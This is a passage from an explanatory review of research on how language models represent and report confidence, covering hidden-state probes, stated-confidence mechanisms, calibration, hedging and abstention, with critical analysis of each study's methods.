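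Another control is to predict one model's success from a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that this usually worked about as well as using the model's own. But the models compared were both right or both wrong on about 75–80% of questions, which could hide any information found only in a model's own hidden states. On the questions where they differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in predicting its success on factual questions and none in mathematics. This fits Teplica and colleagues' finding that the signal arises where the model retrieves facts.

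### Correctness or the model's own judgment

A model would usually endorse its right answers if asked, so a probe trained on correctness may learn to detect endorsement instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by collecting right answers that the model later rejected and wrong answers that it later endorsed. Lu took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it.

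In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Lu trained simple probes on correctness in one domain, either mathematics or film actors. Lu then tested them on conflicting cases from the other domain, where the model rejected right answers and endorsed wrong ones. A probe for correctness should rank the right answers higher, but in all eight tests the probes tended to rank the wrong answers higher, with AUROCs for this reversed order of 0.57 to 0.87. Because Lu selected the cases for this conflict, they don't show how often such reversals happen in ordinary use. A probe that follows endorsement may still measure the model's confidence well, but it is a poor check on wrong answers that the model endorses.

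Probes that read the finished answer can also rely on its wording, which can indicate whether the answer is right. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes on new data. They avoided this problem by making the model answer only YES or NO.

### Information that the answer doesn't use

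Using that design, Villuri and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument it had not been trained on.

The gap between the YES and NO logits also separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. The gap was larger for valid conclusions but favoured YES for both kinds, so it worked like a decision variable with a misplaced cutoff. Choosing a new cutoff using other forms of argument raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the logit gap was almost as informative as the probe (0.980 against 0.989).

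Comparing a probe with the logit gap therefore shows how much of the probe's information is already available in the output. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, as Cacioli did with numbers.

### New topics

Some probes carry over to new subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on trivia and tested them on other questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.83 on trivia, 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.77 on Olympic medals and 0.71 on birth years. A baseline using only the question's text did better than the probe on trivia for most of the six models, but worse on nearly all the new factual topics. When a model answered "I don't know", its hidden state tended to lie at the low-confidence end of the probe's scale. But on school mathematics problems,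 the probes' AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.60.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. The table shows results for one of the more robust designs, based on Azaria and Mitchell's and applied to a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers as well as possible for rejecting bad ones, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

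| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (probability of the answer's tokens) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat the answer's probability only when it had been trained on the same dataset. The drop on other datasets was smaller when another language model judged which answers were right, so part of the drop depends on the grading method.

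A probe retrained on new data can still find the information, but it lies in a different direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common, and that a combination of several did not transfer reliably. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), probes on some summary features of the hidden states ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders, depending on their training data. Liang and colleagues' distance to the nearest basin failed on new topics in a similar way.

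Training a probe on several datasets at once can help it transfer to new ones. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), this raised the average AUROC on unseen datasets from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B, but only from 0.500 to 0.503 for the much older GPT-2. Transfer also varies between newer models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. On new datasets, a Llama model's probes kept 81% of their advantage over this baseline, while those of a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the baseline on average.

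A probe's calibration needs a separate check on new data, because the probe can still rank answers well after its probabilities become less accurate. The forecasting probe's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.044 on the test questions to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, though it was still lower than the 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

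## How a model produces a statement of confidence

A probe lets a researcher read confidence from a model's hidden states, but when a user asks the model how sure it is, the model has to generate the number itself. It might convert the strength of its original preference into a number, or it might evaluate the finished answer separately.

### Reading out a choice or judging it

In a first-order account of confidence, the same signal determines both the choice and the confidence, as in the model behind the folded X. Suppose that A and B are equally likely, and that the signal $X$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if A is true and −1 if B is true. An observer who chooses A when $X$ is positive and B when it is negative should have a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-2|X|})$, which is never below one half. The observer can be unsure of its choice but can't conclude that it was probably wrong,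 because a signal that favoured the other option would have led it to choose that option.

In a second-order account, a partly separate signal evaluates the choice. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* treats this evaluation as the same calculation one person would use to judge another person's decision. Suppose the second signal is as strong as the first and has independent noise. The observer picks A 84% of the time when A is true and 16% of the time when B is true, so its choice alone gives odds of about 5.3 to 1 in favour of A. A second signal of −1.5 multiplies those odds by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, which reduces them to 0.26. Confidence in the choice drops to 0.21, so the observer can tell that picking A was probably a mistake.

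An observer that keeps adding evidence to the same total after choosing can also notice an error without a separate evaluator. For example, a total of 0.5 leads it to choose A. A late signal of −1.5 then lowers the total to −1, and its confidence in A falls to 0.12.

In a language model, the first-order signal would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But the limit of one half doesn't apply to open questions. If the most probable answer has a probability of only 0.3, a model could report that its answer is probably wrong just by reading out that number. Detecting errors is therefore weak evidence for a second-order process. Stated confidence that contained information missing from the token probabilities would be better evidence.

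### Confidence stored before the request

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model works out its confidence only when requested, or as soon as the answer is complete, storing the result for later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A position in a transformer can't use information from later positions, so the hidden state at the line break can't be a response to the request.

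They first tried steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. They computed the vector by subtracting the average hidden state for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were right, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the stated confidence. Both effects were strongest at layers 21–25. Steering also worked at the final colon, just before the report, but only in later layers (30–35). It had no effect one position after the line break.

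Next, the researchers tested whether the line break alone held the information behind the model's stated confidence. They replaced the vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level even on answers the model had been sure of. Then they restored the original hidden state at the line break, leaving the averages in place for the answer's tokens. At layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the hidden state one position later instead recovered none.

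The restored state might have carried the content of the answer instead of the model's confidence in it. Swapping line-break states between questions tested this possibility. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the model's reported confidence on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised it on a low-confidence question. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar confidence. The text of the question and answer stayed the same throughout.

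Finally, they traced how confidence reaches the report by blocking attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the reports, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect at layers 22–28. Blocking the final colon's direct attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than in a control condition. The confidence therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break, and then to the final colon.

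Most of these results also held for Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B. However, replacing the line-break state with an average disrupted Gemma's reports but had no effect on Magistral's. Magistral's reasoning also carried information about the eventual report, especially towards the end of the reasoning, so the model probably did not need the copy at the line break.

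With the longer prompt, stopping every later position from reading the answer changed 70% of Gemma's confidence reports. When only the line break could read the answer, 40% still changed, well above the control. So some information probably reaches the report through the words of the request, and Gemma could do some of its evaluation there, after the request has begun. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the "dominant rather than the sole" pathway.

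They also conclude that models compute confidence automatically as they answer, which goes a little further than the experiments support. The prompt began by announcing a question and an answer that the model had previously given, which may have led the model to evaluate that answer. In an ordinary conversation, the model has no indication that its answer will be evaluated.

### What the stored state adds

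Gemma's stated confidence seems to depend on more than the token probabilities of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

This counts against a simple readout. But all six summaries describe only the wording the model wrote. An answer's probability can be split among several wordings, as with Saint Basil's Cathedral, so the answer's total probability might explain more of the model's reported confidence than these summaries did.

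In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stored state also helps a model detect its mistakes. They showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 TriviaQA questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma called 98% of its right answers correct, and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.74). A probe at the line break, before the model had read the request for a verdict, reached an AUROC of at least 0.89.

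Scrambling the answer removed nearly all of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the state at the line break brought back about 74% of it. Averaging out that state alone did not reduce this ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

These results fit a second-order account, but they also fit a model that keeps processing the same evidence after it answers. The extra information also does not make stated confidence better than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the error-detection study, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 for token probabilities. The stored state may track something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it mostly reflects readiness to stand by an answer.

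In some tasks, the model may also begin its evaluation before it answers. On TriviaQA, changing the hidden state just before the answer did not affect the reported confidence. But Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from that state in their multiple-choice study of abstention. The signal was absent before the model had read the options, so the results may differ because a multiple-choice question gives the model candidate answers to evaluate before it responds.

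### Accuracy and stated confidence at right angles

Smaller models' stated confidence is often nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage. On the same questions, probes on their hidden states separate right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the stated confidence does not reflect.

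In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the failure in the geometry of the hidden states. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge and questions that invite common misconceptions. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. In another, they told it not to solve the problem and asked how confident it was that it could. They trained one probe to predict how often the model got a problem right across 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence.

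Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two probes. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways. In Qwen, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the result means only that the probes' directions are not aligned. Their readings could still agree. For example, if two of the numbers in a hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will always agree with one that reads only the second, even though their directions are perpendicular.

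Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests with ten directions for each quantity. The stated-confidence probe kept 96–99% of its predictive power after they removed the ten directions for accuracy. Even the combinations of directions whose readings agreed best had a correlation of at most 0.40 at any layer. So the model's estimate of its accuracy and its stated confidence overlap a little in the hidden states but are mostly separate.

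Adding the stated-confidence direction to the hidden states also changed the models' confidence reports. In Llama, average stated confidence on mathematics problems ranged from 18% under a strong downward push to 86% under a strong upward push. Miao and Ungar could therefore steer each report towards the accuracy probe's estimate, which made the reports much better calibrated. That estimate came from an outside probe trained on marked answers, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found it by itself.

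They also compared the two directions when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. The cosine similarity, which had reached +0.26 when the model only gave a rating, fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but written reasoning can't be the cause, because they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any. Being asked to solve the problem may change the hidden states.

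These results and the TriviaQA experiments concern different judgments. A model that has not yet tried a problem has no answer to evaluate, so its rating can depend only on the problem and on what the model represents about its own ability.

### Components that raise the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions from three datasets, then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For a finer measure of confidence, they subtracted the average logit of six low numbers, such as 10, from the average logit of six high ones, such as 90.

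They then replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and kept the cases where this sharply lowered the measure. In these cases, the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. They traced the connections that accounted for the drop to a small set of feed-forward steps and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections lowered the measure by 74–79%. Within each model, most of the top ten components were the same across datasets.

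A control in Qwen suggests that these components don't respond to whether an answer is false. The table shows how the measure changed when the model's wrong answer was replaced with alternatives.

| Replacement answer | Change in the confidence measure |
|---|---|
| The right answer | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | −8.24 |
| Another plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

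The drop was about the same whether the replacement was true or false, so these components seem to favour whatever the model had answered. But this holds only for the selected cases. In other cases, inserting the true answer raised the model's confidence, and the ten components most responsible were all different. The models therefore have some components that respond to the truth, at least on some questions.

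In Qwen, the circuit for stated confidence shared only three of its top ten components with the circuit that retrieves the answer. Teplica and colleagues had found that the confidence a probe can read comes largely from the parts of the model that retrieve facts. If both results hold for the same model, the retrieval process leaves evidence of its reliability in the hidden states, but other components largely determine the confidence the model states.

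Weakening the circuit lowered Llama's calibration error on one dataset from 0.57 to 0.02. This supports the claim that the circuit raises confidence, but it doesn't mean the model's confidence ratings became better at identifying errors. Lowering every rating would also reduce calibration error in a model that is nearly always too confident, and a simple fitted adjustment of the ratings reached an error of 0.008.

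### Hedging, abstaining and giving a score

A model can also express doubt by writing "might" or "I don't know". Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared such wording with numerical scores from Qwen3-4B, which answered without written reasoning. In one of their 450 short stories, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the model should express uncertainty about the blue box, and it did so far more often in words than in numbers.

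They then looked for internal features (recurring patterns of activity in the feed-forward steps) that push the model towards words such as "might". They strengthened the top 20 while the model answered the stories it had got wrong.

| Way of expressing doubt | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by strengthening the features |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
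| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

When Mazzaccara and colleagues suppressed the same 20 features on stories where the model had correctly hedged, it stopped hedging entirely. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty had no effect on the confident answers. They conclude that certainty is this model's default, and that a small group of features has to override it before the model expresses doubt.

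The researchers selected the features for their effect on hedging words, but the features also had some effect on abstention. They barely changed the model's numerical confidence scores, perhaps because the model already gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 in the cases it got wrong. The scores may therefore depend on a different mechanism, or on the same mechanism but with an influence too weak to change them.

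The comparison between the formats isn't quite fair, however. The abstention prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if the story didn't settle the question, while the numerical prompt asked only how confident it was about the answer. A model could give 5 out of 5 because it was certain that the story didn't settle the question. Even so, a model that reports its confidence poorly as a number may still express doubt in words.

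### Confidence from written reasoning

When a model reasons at length before answering, it may mention several candidate answers and go back and forth between them. Its stated confidence could then be a summary of that text. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this idea on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 270 factual and mathematical questions. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

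Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.56). The AUROC rose to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and to 0.88 with more. Part of this improvement could have come from the model solving the mathematics problems, but on questions of fact, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed (51% to 53%). Semantic entropy over ten short answers, which took about as many tokens, did slightly better at 0.89.

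Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. They used the entropy of these estimates to measure uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own reports. They conclude that DeepSeek has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and has to write out the alternatives first.

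The reader's success shows that the text contained enough information to rank the answers about equally well, but not that DeepSeek took its confidence from the text. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so about two-thirds of the variation in one is unexplained by the other. The prompt had also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. In the paper's example, DeepSeek remarks during its reasoning that its confidence is high, so a reader could sometimes pick up a judgment that DeepSeek had already made.

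The model may still have had a usable internal signal when its reports without reasoning were weak. The variation in its short answers, measured by semantic entropy, already revealed its uncertainty. Gemma's reports on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.71 without written reasoning, so at least one model can produce an informative report with no written alternatives to summarise.

In Magistral, moving a line-break state from one question to another changed the stated confidence even though the reasoning in the prompt stayed the same, so the model did not produce that confidence only by rereading the reasoning. But the line break comes after the reasoning, so its state could be a summary of the alternatives in that reasoning, stored before anyone asks for the model's confidence.

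This alone doesn't show self-knowledge, because a model could judge its own answer just as it would judge anyone else's. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma false answers that it had not written, it detected even the plausible ones more easily than its own mistakes. That is partly expected, since its own mistakes are the answers it had found most convincing. A stricter test would check whether a model judges its own answers better than an equally capable model does when shown the same text.

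## What stated confidence tracks

A model's stated confidence seems to depend partly on information stored with its answer and partly on components that raise the confidence it states. That confidence could agree with the probability the model gives its answer, with whether that answer is correct, with both or with neither.

Stated confidence can agree with answer probability in how it ranks answers, in its level, or both. Calibration is separate because it depends on how many answers are right. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the model states confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The rankings are the same, but the stated confidences are much higher. If about 70% of such answers are right, the answer probabilities may be calibrated, but the stated confidence is too high. Levels can also be close when rankings are unrelated. If both measures vary independently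 at random between 0.9 and 1, they are never more than 0.1 apart, but neither helps predict the other.

### Thirty models compared

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes all three comparisons for 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered fixed-option questions from eight tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option.

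Across individual questions, the average correlation between the ratings and the probabilities was only 0.135. When both measures were averaged over a whole setting (one model, one task and one prompt), the correlation was 0.48, mostly because instruction-tuned models had higher values than base models on both measures. The correlation between these averages was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Someone who saw only the averages could easily conclude that the ratings follow the probabilities.

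| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between rating and probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of the rating | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054), and the difference in distance is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.044). The difference in calibration error is much clearer. Instruction-tuned models therefore gave worse-calibrated ratings, with no reliable change in how well those ratings followed the answer probabilities.

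Stated confidence can correlate weakly with answer probability even when a model doesn't misreport its confidence, because there may be little variation in either measure, as when nearly every answer has a probability close to 1 and nearly every rating is a 9 or a 10. Larger instruction-tuned models often had probabilities close to 1, while smaller base models often gave ratings around 8 or 10. Among base models, the correlation rose with size as the ratings became more varied. Among instruction-tuned models, it stayed flat or fell. More widely spread ratings went with higher correlations but also with larger distances from the answer probabilities, so ratings that use more of the scale can rank answers by probability without matching the probabilities themselves.

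The two measures can also agree when neither reliably indicates whether an answer is correct. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, accuracy was fairly low but their correlation was high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both measures may have reflected how familiar the names looked.

Changing the prompt mostly changed how high and how varied the ratings were. When the examples in the prompt all had the same confidence score, the models' ratings bunched together and the correlation weakened. Opening the prompt with criticism, approval or irrelevant text raised the ratings and made them follow the answer probabilities less closely. Telling the models to reflect the probabilities in their final layer made no significant difference. Asking for a rating did not seem to affect the answers, since accuracy was the same without it.

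Even a poorly calibrated confidence rating can be useful for ranking answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence levels raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. This was a small test on one model, but it shows that a finer scale can improve accuracy.

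### Hedged wording and newer models

People seldom ask a chatbot to rate its confidence as a number, so its wording may matter more. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to convert phrases such as "I believe" and "possibly" into scores, using people's ratings of how confident each phrase sounded. They then tested several chatbots on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The table compares the chatbots' ordinary wording, their wording when prompted to hedge if unsure, and their numerical ratings.

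| Model | ECE, ordinary wording | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, number | AUROC, ordinary wording | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Claude Sonnet 4's numerical confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, but its wording was informative once it was prompted to hedge. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Numerical and verbal confidence are therefore separate signals, even within a single model.

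Some of the improvement from hedging may come from abstention. Tao and colleagues left abstentions out of ECE but counted "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence in AUROC. This choice rewards a model for declining questions it would get wrong. They also kept only about a quarter of 50,000 human ratings and discarded those far from the norm, so their scores don't reflect the full disagreement among readers. They acknowledge that one reader may take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

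These chatbots are no longer the leading ones, and public evidence on the calibration of their successors is thin. Developers tend to report capabilities and leave out calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found for an earlier group of models. Anthropic does report how often Claude Mythos 5.1, since replaced by Mythos 5.2, abstains on factual questions it must answer from memory. It abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score. A lower threshold for answering would produce this pattern even if the model's confidence in each answer had not changed, so the result is weak evidence about calibration.

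Kumaran asked Gemini Flash 3, a recent reasoning model, for its confidence on four sets of questions. Its ratings distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones only weakly, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.68.

### Rate the answer, then stand by it or withdraw it

If stated confidence follows neither answer probability nor correctness closely, it may follow something else. Kumaran tested whether it predicts what a model later does with its answer. The model first answered a question. In a separate call, it saw the question and its answer and rated its confidence, either with one of ten labels or with a number from 0 to 100. In another call, it again saw the question and its answer, and chose whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. The earlier calls did not mention abstention. (Kumaran calls giving the answer "committing", which is different from answer commitment.)

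The main measure is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term measures how well a confidence signal distinguishes between answers the model later withdraws and answers it keeps. The second measures how well the same signal distinguishes between wrong and right answers. A positive gap means confidence is a better predictor of whether the model will keep an answer than of whether the answer is right.

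Kumaran tested four models on multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question. The models answered without writing out their reasoning. For comparison, Kumaran used the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling fitted on separate questions.

| Questions and model | Labels | Numbers | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
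| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Median | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of the ratings were 100.

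The labels' gap is large more because they predict correctness badly than because they predict abstention well. They predicted abstention about as well as answer probability did in six of the eight combinations, with AUROCs within 0.03 of each other. In the other two, the labels did much better for Gemma 4 and answer probability did much better for GPT-4o. So stated confidence isn't generally a better guide than answer probability to whether the model will abstain. But the labels were worse at predicting correctness in all eight combinations, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64, against 0.62 to 0.79 for answer probability.

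The models' decisions had some connection with correctness, since they withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prompt included a warning to be careful and a note that some questions had no correct option. When Kumaran removed this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gaps stayed about the same: +0.16 for labels, +0.20 for numbers and +0.01 for answer probability.

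The pattern for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models, Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. They answered four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, which requires expert knowledge and free-form answers. The gap for labels was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The gap for answer probability was close to zero in the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure it, but this comparison is less informative than before because reasoning tends to push the probability of the final answer towards 1. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of the seven.

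### What a threshold would do

A positive gap doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is only a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the model withdraws every answer below 0.75. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. But some answers with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong and some with 0.6 are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.72. The gap is +0.28, larger than any in Kumaran's table.

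Kumaran recognises this problem. A softer threshold would shrink the gap, but the models' thresholds are unknown, so the size of the gap can't settle the question. Answer probability might have no gap simply because the model applies its threshold to a different estimate of correctness.

To separate the explanations, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could account for. For each model and set of questions, this means fitting a straight line that predicts stated confidence from answer probability, and keeping what is left over:

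$$\text{residual} = \text{stated confidence} - (a + b \times \text{answer probability})$$

Kumaran argues that if the truth-only explanation is right, the residual should be measurement noise and predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also contains a separate readiness to stand by the answer, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from answer probability whatever the confidence labels accounted for.

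| What remains | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, without answer probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Answer probability, without labels | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of the labels predicted abstention but, on average, not correctness. The strength of the effect varied widely. The labels kept about 90% of their above-chance power to predict abstention for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, but only 17% for GPT-4o on the same questions. Also removing each answer's actual correctness, or the question's difficulty, barely changed what was left in the labels.

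### How far the residual test succeeds

The test gives good evidence against one version of the truth-only explanation. If stated confidence predicted abstention because it contained information about correctness that answer probability lacked, the residual should have predicted correctness too. Instead, in several combinations, a lower residual went with more right answers. Kumaran treats this reversal as especially strong evidence, but the subtraction itself can produce it. If the two signals share something unrelated to correctness, such as a tendency to rise for familiar topics, subtracting the part of stated confidence that varies with answer probability can remove too much.

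The test doesn't show that the remaining part is readiness to stand by an answer, because an error in the model's estimate of correctness would have the same effect. Suppose a model overestimates its chance of being right whenever a question mentions someone famous. The error raises its stated confidence and also makes it more likely to stand by its answer, because that decision depends on the same estimate. The error is unrelated to whether the answer is right, so it would remain after the subtraction and predict abstention but not correctness.

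Kumaran's prediction for the truth-only explanation holds only if the noise enters the report and not the decision. But in Kumaran's own description of that explanation, the model applies its threshold to the noisy confidence. For normally distributed signals and a threshold that rejects half the answers, the AUROC with which the noise alone predicts abstention is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2}}$$

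where $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise and the stated confidence. If noise makes up half of the variance in stated confidence, $\rho$ is 0.71 and the AUROC is 0.83. Noise that makes up only a tenth of the variance would already give about 0.64, the median in Kumaran's results.

A shared error is quite plausible in this experiment. The rating and decision prompts both include the question and the model's earlier answer, so that answer could cause the same error in both responses. The model computes its answer probability earlier, from a context that doesn't yet contain an answer.

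The residual test therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Kumaran's. The model's stated confidence and its later decision share a component that the answer probability lacks and that doesn't help predict correctness. This component could be a readiness to stand by the answer or a mistaken belief that the answer is right. One way to test this would be to tell the model that errors have serious consequences before asking for its confidence. Its stated confidence should fall if the component is readiness to stand by the answer, and stay the same if it is a belief about correctness.

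The residual test is even weaker for the reasoning models. Stated confidence kept a median of about 87% of its power to predict abstention after Kumaran controlled for correctness and answer probability. But answer probability contained little information in these models, so controlling for it could not have removed much of that power.

### The hidden state after the answer

Kumaran then looked inside Gemma 4 31B, at the position just after the answer, where earlier work had found information that the model uses to report its confidence. One probe predicted whether the answer was right, and another predicted whether the model would later withdraw it. The first reached an AUROC of about 0.66 and the second reached 0.94, although the model had not yet read anything about abstaining. Stated confidence and answer probability combined predicted withdrawal with an AUROC of only about 0.82. In Gemma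 3 27B, the two probes reached 0.64 and 0.95.

Kumaran concludes that this state is organised mainly around the later decision, but the two probes had very different tasks. Both models ran without randomness, and the request to stand by the answer or withdraw it had the same wording each time. Any difference between a model's decisions on two questions must therefore come from the earlier part of the prompt, which contains the question, the options and the answer. The hidden states for that part must contain the information that determines the decision. They may not contain enough to determine whether the answer is correct, because that depends on facts the model may not know. The AUROC of 0.94 does show that a single position contains much of what determines the decision in a form that a simple probe can read, but it doesn't show that the model has already decided.

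The signal may also develop earlier than Kumaran suggests. The probe for the decision reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, which Kumaran takes as evidence that the signal emerges mostly after the model has answered. But the answer options come after that position, so some of the later increase could come from reading them.

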